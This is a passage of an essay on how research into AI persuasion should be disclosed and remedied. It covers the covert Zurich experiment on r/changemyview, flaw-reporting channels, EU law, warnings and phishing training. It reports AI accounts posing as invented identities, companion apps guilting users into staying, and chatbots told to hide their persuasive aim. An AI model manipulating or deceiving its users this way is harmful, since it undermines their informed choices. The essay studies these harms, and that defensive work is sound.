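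The comparison with humans is weaker than it looks. The researchers randomized posts only among the three AI groups, and the human figure comes from ordinary comments on the forum. The AI accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers dropped every post that had since disappeared from the forum, which left 478. If people tend to delete a post when they lose interest in the argument, dropping those posts would inflate the AI's score. The researchers did not say in the abstract whether they treated the human comments the same way. The Decoder reported totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a success rate of about 8%. That is still nearly three times the human figure, but less than half of the headline 18%.

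In many of the comments, the AI accounts claimed invented identities, including a survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to label 1,532 of the comments, from 33 accounts, and found that 42.9% claimed some identity in the first person, such as a profession or an experience. Jaidka and Ahmed could not tell which experimental group each comment belonged to, so their study cannot show whether the false identities won more deltas. The researchers who ran the experiment also falsely told the model they used to guess users' personal details that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". 404 Media published that prompt in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

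According to the researchers, no user of the forum ever suspected that AI had written the comments, which they took as a hint that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities. But Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that, according to a Reddit spokesperson, the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward. The moderators later listed only 13 accounts as still active, which supports this claim, though Reddit may have removed the other 20 or so for reasons unrelated to AI.

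### From notice to withdrawal

An ethics committee at the university had considered the project in April 2024, as one of four proposed studies. It called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers went ahead without following it. The moderators later complained that the team had also switched from the values-based arguments the committee had approved to personalized ones, without consulting it again.

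Responsibility for the study is still unclear. The university told Swissinfo that the researchers were responsible because the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before starting the study (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*). But the university's ethics commission told the moderators that the principal investigator had received a formal warning.

The researchers first wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment was over. They apologized for breaking the forum's ban on AI comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators, who would have refused permission, complained to the university and waited for its answer before telling the forum on 26 April. Their post, *META: Unauthorized Experiment on CMV* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), included the university's reply that it could not forbid publication of the study and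 considered the risks minimal.

Two days later Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. Reddit banned the remaining accounts. Within days the researchers apologized to the forum, withdrew their draft and promised not to publish the results or use the data again. The university said the researchers had decided this on their own, but they were under heavy pressure. One of them told a colleague that they were receiving dozens of death threats, according to The Atlantic's *'The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen'* (2025).

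No lawsuit or formal data-protection inquiry appears to have followed. Reddit later allowed the moderators to release an archive of the AI comments, which Jaidka and Ahmed studied. The abstract also remained available because the news site Retraction Watch had saved a copy while reporting its article *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*.

An AI safe harbour would have done little for the researchers. The developers of the three models could have promised not to close the researchers' accounts, but the legal threat came from Reddit. The experiment would probably also have failed HackerOne's test of good faith, which requires research to be designed to avoid harm to individuals. It is hard to describe a study that way when it has machines pose as rape survivors to unsuspecting people.

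### Two reasons to withhold results

The moderators opposed publication because they thought it would "dramatically encourage further intrusion by researchers". They wrote that researchers who violate a community should expect their paper to go unpublished. Still, one moderator told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers, especially those who asked first. The moderators also thought little would be lost without the paper, since OpenAI had already used a downloaded copy of the forum's posts to test how persuasive its models were, without experimenting on the forum's members.

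The researchers thought the results would help defenders. Their abstract urged platforms to build better ways of detecting AI accounts, and they believed evidence from a real forum showed the need more clearly than a laboratory study could. The university agreed that the results were too important to suppress. Christian Tarsney, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Atlantic that the general finding matched what laboratory experiments had already shown. This overlap is a stronger argument against running the experiment than against publishing the results, because the experiment had already harmed the forum by then.

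The moderators' dispute with the team was about how it got its results, which is a separate matter from whether the results are dangerous to publish. If the same results had come from volunteers, the moderators would have had no objection, but any danger to the public would have been just as great. The moderators did not treat the material as dangerous. They left the comments up so that members could read them in context, and later released the archive.

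Not publishing a study can penalize unethical research even when everyone knows the results, because the researchers still lose credit. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* offers some precedent, describing a paper that its authors retracted after complaints, some of them from people with lived experience of its subject. Not publishing can keep a dangerous method from manipulators only while the method is secret, and here the press had spread the main figures and the abstract describes the whole procedure. The decision mostly withheld the full data and analysis, which critics would need to check the 18% figure.

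The experiment may harm other researchers too. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), the Coalition for Independent Technology Research called the experiment unethical and warned that companies use scandals like this to restrict research in the public interest while continuing to experiment on their own users. If so, one covert study could make developers less willing to offer the safe harbours that researchers have been asking for.

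### What consent costs in realism

The Zurich researchers defended the secrecy by arguing that "an unaware setting was necessary", because real manipulators do not announce themselves. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) supports this reasoning. It found that chatbots persuade people less when people know the chatbot is trying to persuade them, with an estimated reduction of at least 2 points on each of 60 British policy issues. An experiment that told participants everything would therefore underestimate how persuasive a covert persuader is.

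But people can agree to join a study without knowing exactly what it is about. Misinformation researchers often describe a study vaguely or misleadingly at the start and explain its real purpose at the end. *The Hidden Puppet Master* used a version of this method to study AI manipulation. An ethics board approved the deception, participants gave consent before they talked to a chatbot with a hidden incentive, and a full debriefing at the end revealed the deception. The tradeoff was a narrower range of topics, since the team left out extreme and illegal harms.

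Consent also lets researchers repair some of the damage. One of the Zurich accounts argued that the theory of a "controlled demolition" on 9/11 had some merit, and the team had no reliable way to find everyone who read the comment. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) also had AI models argue for conspiracy theories, in experiments with 3,996 Americans. The models raised belief in the theories, but later corrections reversed the effect. These researchers could go back to the same people to correct them and measure how well the correction worked.

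Studies with volunteers can also measure real choices. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured donations to Save the Children and found an AI nearly three times as effective at raising money as professional canvassers. A delta is a weaker measure than a donation or a before-and-after rating, because giving one requires no sacrifice and nobody follows up to see whether the new opinion lasted. The Zurich team worked in a natural setting but gave up much of the control that makes an experiment informative.

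Survey experiments cannot easily show how often people would have such conversations in ordinary life. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) came closer by randomly assigning 3,160 participants to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The participants presumably knew they were in a study, but not that the chatbot was meant to change their minds. On a question with two possible answers, the stealthy chatbot shifted opinion by 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21. Kalla concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through a debate.

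The Zurich accounts did much better than Kalla's stealthy chatbot, even allowing for the different measures, perhaps because of the choice of forum. Although r/changemyview is a real setting, it is unlike most of the internet because people go there to ask strangers to argue with them. A covert experiment there is therefore weak evidence of how easily AI sways the general public. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argued that the large effects found in studies have not turned up in the real world at all. This is useful evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but covert persuasion is hard to detect, and the forum's users missed more than a thousand AI comments in four months.

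Whether people notice AI accounts among ordinary ones is probably the hardest thing to test with consent, because asking for consent alerts them. A platform could still set up a forum for volunteers who agree to meet some AI accounts at some point in the next year, without being told which ones or when. The volunteers would be more suspicious than ordinary users, at least at first, so the study would probably underestimate how often covert accounts go unnoticed. Researchers could roughly estimate that error by checking whether the volunteers catch fewer accounts as the months pass.

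## Who can be notified

In CVD, the finder first tells someone who can fix the flaw, and most large software companies have an address for these reports. A researcher who shows that a chatbot manipulates people, or that a training method makes any chatbot more persuasive, must first find out whether anyone accepts such reports.

### What counts as a flaw

The CVE programme counts something as a vulnerability only if it harms a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A chatbot that talks its user into a bad purchase leaks no data and keeps running normally, so this behaviour does not qualify. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed a wider process for disclosing flaws, which they define as unexpected behaviour outside a model's intent and scope. The intent is what the developer built the model to do, and the scope sets out its limits,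 including known problems that the developer does not plan to fix soon. The developer publishes both in a document called a model card.

A researcher submits sample inputs and outputs and argues that they violate the card. The vendor checks that the samples support the claim, then decides whether the behaviour is a violation. If the vendor rejects the report, the researcher can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine the vendor's confidential data without passing it on.

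Much of this process deals with statistics, because everyone expects machine-learning models to make some mistakes. Any spam filter will miss some junk email, so a single miss is not a flaw, but an easy way to get any email past the filter is. Some failures are bad enough that a single case counts as a flaw. For the rest, the researcher has to show that the samples are not cherry-picked. Cattell and colleagues worried that a damning set of samples may reveal nothing about the system as a whole, and that a vendor may dismiss a valid report on statistical grounds that no outsider can check.

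Manipulation takes more evidence to prove than most flaws. Transcripts can show that a model flatters its users or makes them feel guilty, but Google DeepMind found that the frequency of such tactics did not consistently predict their effect. To show an effect on decisions, a researcher needs a comparison group. Sabour and colleagues found a gap between their hidden-goal and neutral assistants in money decisions (61.4% against 28.3%). To have an 80% chance of confirming a gap of that size at the usual 5% significance level, a vendor would need about 32 people per group, each making one decision.

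Smaller effects need far more people. For a difference of $\delta$ points in average agreement, where individual answers have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

If $\sigma$ is 25 points, which is a guess, OpenAI would need 800 people in each group to check the 3.5-point difference that Hackenburg and colleagues found between two versions of GPT-4o. Adjusting for people's initial opinions would lower that number. The vendor may replace the model before the volunteers finish, and users of an online service usually cannot see or choose the exact version.

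The definition also depends on what the developer chose to write. Cattell and colleagues contrasted Meta's extensive card for Llama 2 with the sparse card for a model by the French company Mistral, which hardly anything could violate. If a card never mentions manipulation, a researcher has little to cite. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw more broadly, as anything that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A manipulative chatbot fits that definition even if its developer never promised anything, though the researcher and the developer may well disagree about what is implicit.

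### Flaws that many developers share

A trick that works on one chatbot often works on others, so telling one vendor may leave the rest exposed. The 2025 position paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which also called for safe harbours, proposed a system for such cases. Longpre and Appel, who co-wrote the paper, summarize its proposals in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

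The researcher would fill in a standard form with the system's name, the time of the test, a description of the flaw, instructions for reproducing it and the policies it violates. For flaws in a model's output, the researcher would also state how often relevant prompts produce the bad output. Each developer would run a reporting programme that covers safety as well as security, accepts anonymous reports and perhaps pays rewards. A Disclosure Coordination Center would act as an intermediary between researchers and developers, much like the Finnish centre that passed on the second Heartbleed report. It would send each report to everyone who might be able to act, including developers, companies that host models, app makers and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, it would also set the publication date and handle requests for more time.

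FLARE-AI is the nearest thing to that centre so far. It is a free web form, designed after consultations with 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Reporters first say whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs them to the authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Only six fields are compulsory. The software then produces a machine-readable report and suggests recipients based on the system the reporter has named, and the reporter chooses among them.

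Most of this routing did not yet work when FLARE-AI was released on 1 July 2026. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described FLARE-AI as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organizations. Reports to anyone else had to be sent by hand.

The existing alternatives are fragmented and inconsistent. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security agencies and public databases of AI failures. Only three let the reporter stay anonymous. OpenAI's security form had 7 fields, while the form run by MITRE, which manages the CVE list, had 53. Only two systems asked whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to, although recipients consider this critical for deciding what to handle first. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers passed reports to competitors whose models might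 share the problem, and many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know these channels existed.

### Whether manipulation is in scope

Many AI companies have no channel for receiving vulnerability reports. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies drawn from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. It found no channel at 36% of them, and only 18% mentioned AI-specific risks. Among the companies that build the underlying models, only 8% had no channel and 48% mentioned AI issues.

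Companies whose policies mention AI issues often exclude those closest to manipulation. They accepted reports of harmful or insecure output in 10 of the 22 cases where a policy mentioned it. They accepted jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety rules, in 3 of 11 mentions, and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model invents, in 1 of 7. But they accepted model extraction, in which an attacker copies the company's model, in 9 of 10. These counts are small, but the pattern is plausible because a stolen model costs the company money. Piao and colleagues did not name manipulation among the 17 types of problem in their tally, though most of the real incidents they examined involved unsafe content rather than technical attacks.

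One reason companies gave for these exclusions makes sense for security but not for manipulation. Google explained that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". In a security attack, this means the attacker is the only person affected. But when a chatbot manipulates its user, the harm happens in the user's own session.

The largest developers' programmes direct reports about manipulation to different places, but none of the four below lists a model manipulating its own user among the findings it will pay for.

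| Developer | Treatment in its reward programme | Where a report can go |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not listed, but possible case by case | The safety bounty programme |
| Anthropic | Out of scope, like all model content | A separate email address |
| Google | Out of scope, like other content issues | The feedback function in the product |
| Microsoft | Usually no reward | The security portal, marked "AI derived harm" |

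The safety programme that OpenAI opened in March 2026 comes closest to accepting findings about manipulation. It lists hijacked or misbehaving AI agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around its account controls. Other flaws may qualify if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A single bad instruction in a product's hidden prompt would meet that test, but a general tendency to flatter people, spread through the whole model by its training, probably would not. For hijacked agents, OpenAI also requires that the attack work at least half the time. A similar rule for manipulation would be hard to apply, because no one can establish a persuasive effect from a single conversation.

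Anthropic's main programme pays only for flaws in infrastructure and code, according to the policy it published in May 2026. The company asks people to email safety issues with enough detail to replicate them. It also asks researchers not to tell any third party about a vulnerability without its written permission, but promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. A researcher could therefore warn several developers about a shared weakness, provided each report covered only the recipient's own product. A separate programme that Anthropic (2025) described was invitation-only and tested particular safety filters, so it was unsuited to unsolicited findings about persuasion.

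Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explained in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that Google has this rule because the feedback function records the model version and the user's context, which the company's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. Google also said it did not think a reward programme was "the right format for addressing content-related issues", according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The feedback function suits someone reporting one bad answer, but not a researcher who has evidence from a controlled experiment with hundreds of people and wants to agree on a publication date.

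Microsoft has the most specific list of harmful content. Its categories include false or misleading material made to manipulate public understanding, content that misrepresents elections, and content that makes illegal activity much easier, which would probably cover help with scams. All three concern what a user does to other people with the AI's help. No category covers Copilot manipulating its own user, though Microsoft notes that the list is not exhaustive and invites reports about safety and social harm. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, but an outsider who catches Copilot manipulating someone can rarely tell whether the cause is OpenAI's model or Microsoft's instructions to it.

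### Developers' own risk policies

How a company handles a report depends partly on whether it treats manipulation as a serious risk. Large developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities they test for before releasing a model. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, rated each model's persuasiveness from low to critical, and in 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had said it would not release a model that posed more than a medium risk. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself, but not persuasiveness.

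OpenAI's stated reason was that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" in the framework, which covers only severe harms of a specific kind. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion by other means, including its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

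The blogger thezvi rejected this reasoning in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. In the first version, the critical level was a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest, and such a model would almost certainly be capable of severe harm. OpenAI's position is easier to defend for today's models, given how little Kalla's stealthy chatbot changed people's opinions. But such a framework is supposed to give warning before a capability becomes dangerous, and OpenAI could have put persuasion in the new version's list of research categories, which is for risks that do not yet meet the criteria.

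The change affects which findings have a clear place to be reported. A report that ChatGPT lies to its users falls under the Model Spec, and a report about a covert political campaign falls under misuse. The rise in GPT-4o's persuasiveness between two versions does not fit any of OpenAI's three alternatives well, since nobody misused the model and the model may not have broken any rule of conduct. Under the first framework, the rise would have been evidence about a risk that OpenAI had promised to measure.

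The second version still seemed to be in use in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* linked to the April 2025 update as the company's current framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold in cybersecurity, a reason unrelated to persuasion.

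Google DeepMind's framework has included harmful manipulation since September 2025. It sets a critical level for models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as the likely result. The company said the addition built on its research into how AI manipulates people, and it was still working on how to measure the risk in 2026, as the nine experiments by Akbulut and colleagues show. A finding about persuasion is therefore relevant to the company's own threshold, but an outside researcher has no dedicated channel for reporting it because Google's reward programme excludes such issues.

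### Regulators

In the European Union, a researcher can also notify the authorities. Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both have applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks either can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

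National market surveillance authorities enforce these bans. Since August 2026, Article 85 has allowed anyone with grounds to suspect a violation to complain to them, which makes them one of the few recipients that by law accept reports of manipulation from outsiders. But the complaint process, unlike a disclosure process, does not require them to keep the finding secret until a fix is ready, coordinate with developers elsewhere or tell the researcher when to publish.

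The Act's reporting duties fall on companies, not researchers, and they concern events that have already done harm. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report serious incidents, such as a death or serious damage to someone's health, usually within 15 days. High-risk systems are those used for purposes the Act lists, such as hiring or credit scoring, and an ordinary chatbot or companion app is usually not one of them. (The rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for most of the listed uses.)

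Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes how companies can comply. It lists four risks that they must always assess, including harmful manipulation, which it describes as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

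OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed the code, and Meta refused. By signing, OpenAI promised European regulators that it would assess a risk it had removed from its own framework three months before the code came out. A researcher with strong evidence about a signatory's model could reasonably send it to both the company and the AI Office. FLARE-AI would not help much with the report to the AI Office, because Longpre and colleagues designed it to coordinate between organizations and it does not format reports for regulators.

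### A companion app that makes users feel guilty for leaving

Companion apps offer an AI friend or partner. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and two colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. After roughly two fifths of them, the AI tried to keep the user there, for example by making them feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or acting as if they could not leave. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased the number of messages people sent after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. People kept talking out of anger or curiosity rather than enjoyment.

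The app's vendor can act on this finding. One of the six apps, Flourish, showed none of these tactics, so a companion app can work without them. The vendor can also check the report easily, without recruiting volunteers, by saying goodbye to the app a few hundred times and counting the manipulative replies. The researcher should notify the vendor first, though many app makers have no channel for reports and others would probably classify this one as a content issue.

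If the vendor does nothing and the app uses another company's model, the researcher can notify that company, which can enforce its terms of use. The researcher can also notify app stores, which can remove the app. In the EU, a market surveillance authority could investigate under Article 5, but a few more minutes of chat are unlikely to count as significant harm. A record of lonely or very young users staying up night after night would make a stronger case. In the United States, the researcher can notify the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they test their companion chatbots for harm and how they make money from users' engagement.

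Manipulation differs from an ordinary bug mainly because the company responsible can profit from it. Software vendors may bear little of the cost of their flaws, but they seldom earn anything from them. A companion app earns more from subscriptions or advertising when people stay longer, so its owner may regard the manipulative farewell as a feature, and may even have designed it.

Under the definition by Cattell and colleagues, a reply that keeps users talking is not a flaw if the model card says that the app is meant to do this, so the owner could be right. Their independent panel would not solve the problem, because it compares the model's behaviour with a card that the vendor wrote. The panel would have to apply a standard from outside the company, such as the ban in Article 5.

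Private notice may even make matters worse. A software vendor has no reason to use an exploit against its own customers, but a company that sells AI companions could use a ranking of farewell messages by effectiveness to choose which ones to send. In the study, people who saw the manipulative replies were more inclined to quit the app and complain about it, which gives vendors some reason to hold back. But clingy or coercive messages caused the strongest reaction, so a vendor that cared only about revenue might drop those and keep the subtler ones.

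A researcher in this position should probably tell someone with no financial interest before telling the vendor, or at the same time. That could be a regulator or the coordination centre that the 2025 position paper proposed, if such a centre existed. The report to the vendor could give the rate of manipulative farewells and a few examples, but leave out which worked best.

### A persuasion method for open-weight models

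Hackenburg and colleagues could have notified several organizations before publishing the reward-model method that made a small Llama model much more persuasive. Each organization controlled one part of the method.

Meta made the Llama model but can't control downloaded copies. It also has no obvious flaw to fix, since the gain came from the reward model. The team trained the reward model using OpenAI's service, so OpenAI could watch for other customers who submit large sets of persuasive conversations. However, a manipulator could switch to an open-weight reward model.

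Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and datasets, could refuse to distribute a ready-made persuasion model or the conversations needed to train one. Those conversations are the hard part to reproduce, so a warning to Hugging Face might be the most useful one, but it would have to arrive before anyone uploaded the files. Social media companies would also benefit from a warning, because covert persuaders would work on their sites.

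European law adds little. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and so has to meet the incident-reporting duty, if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the amount of training text and by six. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words), that gives

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) \approx 7 \times 10^{23}$$

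This is about a fourteenth of the threshold. The method makes a model more persuasive without making it larger, so a rule based on size doesn't cover it. The AI Office might still want to know about it, because it is relevant to how signatories of the code should assess their larger models.

The coordination centre in the 2025 proposal would suit this case better than a report to any single vendor, because it would notify hosting services and app makers as well as developers. It could warn everyone with some control over the method. But a leak becomes more likely as more companies receive the details in confidence, and none of them can make the method stop working.

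### A finding about who is susceptible

Suppose a study larger and more careful than those so far showed that people over 75 are far more likely than younger adults to obey a certain kind of AI-written message about their bank account. The researchers would have no vendor to notify, because the weakness would be in people rather than in an AI model, and a criminal could write the same message by hand.

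FLARE-AI would accept a description of the problem, and the reporter would answer yes to its question about bad intent. But it suggests recipients based on the system named in the report, and this finding does not concern any one system. Developers' forms cover only their own products. An EU authority can act against a system that exploits people's age, but only once someone has identified one.

Some organizations could still use the information. Banks could delay unusual payments by older customers, email providers could filter such messages, and model developers could train their models to refuse to write them. Charities for older people could warn their members. None of them has agreed to receive confidential research or to tell the others about it, so the researcher would have to find the right person at each organization and explain why the result should stay private for a while.

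People over 75 are best placed to protect themselves, but nobody can tell them in confidence, because a warning that reaches millions of older people also reaches the criminals who want to deceive them. The people who found the Heartbleed flaw, by contrast, could warn a handful of OpenSSL developers before attackers learned of it.

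## What could count as a fix

A private report is useful only if the recipient can do something about the problem. The OpenSSL developers were able to fix theirs by adding the missing length check, and anyone could test the new version by sending it a false length. Operators could download it for free, and once it was installed on a server, the attack stopped working there for good, with no loss to honest users. Operators who could not update at once could switch the heartbeat off, because hardly anyone needed it.

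That patch removed the flaw, was easy to test and distribute, lasted, and broke nothing useful. Many patches fall short on at least one of these counts, but software vendors can usually come close to meeting them all.

### Why people are harder to patch

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that weaknesses in social life are on average much harder to fix than weaknesses in software. They were objecting to AI researchers who borrowed arguments from software security to justify publishing models that could write convincing fake news. Programmers can often write a software patch within weeks, and it then reaches users over the internet, often automatically. Other fields lack such a convenient fix. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to give up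 master keys, which are useful, and change the locks by hand in every building that used them.

Their example of a social weakness is a 2019 phone call to the head of a British energy company. Criminals used AI to imitate the voice of the chief executive of its German parent and asked for an urgent payment of €220,000 to a supplier in Hungary. The victim recognized the voice and sent the money. The "vulnerability" is that people treat a familiar voice as strong evidence of who is speaking. They are nearly always right to do so, and colleagues and families rely on it every day. Operators could switch off the heartbeat feature, but people would lose far more than the fraud costs if they stopped trusting familiar voices.

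Shevlane and Dafoe had similar doubts about simply warning society that more of what people read may be fake. Checking everything is a burden, and people who become more suspicious may also stop believing things that are true.

They called their analysis preliminary and based it on examples rather than measurements. Researchers have since measured how well several kinds of fix work on people.

### Warnings

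Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has required companies that provide chatbots there to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. In the week before the rule took effect, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr ran an experiment to test whether this kind of warning protects users. Their paper, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, describes how 1,500 British adults talked for two to six rounds with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and used the facts-and-evidence prompt that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues, including an instruction to hide its aim.

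Participants who saw no notice became 12.6 points more favourable to the policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. A prominent "AI-generated" label made no meaningful difference, and the shift in that group was 13.1 points. A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's aim and its actual instructions, and their views moved by only 6.3 points.

The label probably failed because it told people nothing new. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had been talking to a chatbot, and 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. Learning the chatbot's aim did change how people listened, and they reported arguing back more in their heads.

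Everyone in the experiment had the conversation, so part of each shift may have another cause, such as answering the same questions twice. The gap between the groups is more reliable. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured the gap only once, right after the conversation, and warned that people may stop paying attention to such notices as they get used to them.

A bigger difficulty is that the operator has to be honest about its own aims. Suppose that 30% of persuasive chatbots reveal their intent and the rest show only the AI label. (The 30% is an assumption, not an estimate.) The average shift is then

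$$0.3 \times 6.3 + 0.7 \times 13.1 \approx 11.1$$

points, about 16% less than 13.1. Even that is generous. The operators who comply would mostly be charities, companies and campaigns with little to hide, and anyone who talks to one of the others still gets the full 13.1 points. If the compliant operators account for only a tenth of all conversations, the average falls by just 5%. Compliance also has a cost. Participants who learned the chatbot's aim thought worse of the campaign behind it and supported stronger penalties against it, so a campaign has good reason to leave the notice out unless someone checks.

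A warning from a third party avoids this problem. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, one on housing policy with GPT-4.1 and one on 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Before talking with a chatbot, people read a short text explaining that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasize one side of an issue. The text did not specify whether this chatbot was doing so. On average, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48%. In the second experiment, also telling some participants which way the chatbot would argue added no significant protection.

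The 48% is an average of percentage reductions. In points, the pooled reduction was 2.1, compared with a shift of about 8.4 among people who got no warning. That is about a quarter, although the two averages weight the topics differently and the 8.4 is very uncertain.

The warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI in general, so it seems to have few side effects. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether it also makes people resist good advice.

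A browser maker, an employer or a school could give such a warning without the operator's consent. In the experiments, however, people read the warning just before the chat and gave their opinions right after the chat. A manipulator's own app will not display the warning, and it is unclear whether one someone read last month would still help.

### Training

Employers have been trying for about twenty years to teach staff not to fall for phishing, so phishing training provides the best available evidence on training outside a laboratory. Typically, a company sends its staff fake phishing emails, and anyone who clicks the link lands on a page that explains the mistake.

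In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues followed more than 19,500 employees of a Californian healthcare organization through eight months of simulated phishing in 2023. They randomly assigned the employees to four groups that saw different kinds of training after a click, or to a control group that saw only an error page. Training reduced the failure rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more, since some emails fooled 1% or 2% of recipients and others about 30%. More than half of the employees clicked on at least one link during the study.

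The effect was likely small in part because few people did the training. Over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who had finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing later tests than those who had not, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Laboratory studies of phishing training tend to show better results, and Ho and colleagues pointed out that volunteers in those studies often spend several minutes on the material.

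Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, found no benefit among 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. Each employee received one fake email within three months of the training period, and 10.5% of trained employees clicked, compared with 9.8% of untrained ones. The title slightly overstates the result, because the company had to train almost everyone to comply with regulations, which left only 462 people in the control group. The true effect could therefore be anything from about two percentage points fewer clicks to about three and a half more, a range that includes a benefit like the one in the healthcare trial.

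*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analyzed logs from 17 simulated phishing campaigns that a large American university sent to 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. Of the employees who clicked on one fake email, 20% clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who hadn't clicked. Most of this gap reflected lasting differences between people. After adjusting for those differences, Hydari and colleagues still estimated that a click, which always led to a training page, made a click on the next email between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points more likely. They could not separate the effect of the page from that of the click.

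Training pages that explained the emotions or mental shortcuts behind the mistake, and urged people to report suspicious emails, seemed to remove most of the extra risk. But employees who engaged with the training were more likely to click again than those who dismissed it, perhaps because a mistake without consequences made them bolder. This was not a randomized trial, so these differences may have other explanations.

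People also forget what they learn. Ho and colleagues reviewed earlier studies in which security quiz scores returned to their starting level after four or five months, and one in which the gains disappeared after a month. They also described a trial in which trained employees did no better than employees who had only received emails warning of the consequences of failing. Much of the benefit of training may therefore come from reminding people that phishing exists, and training would be an expensive way to do that.

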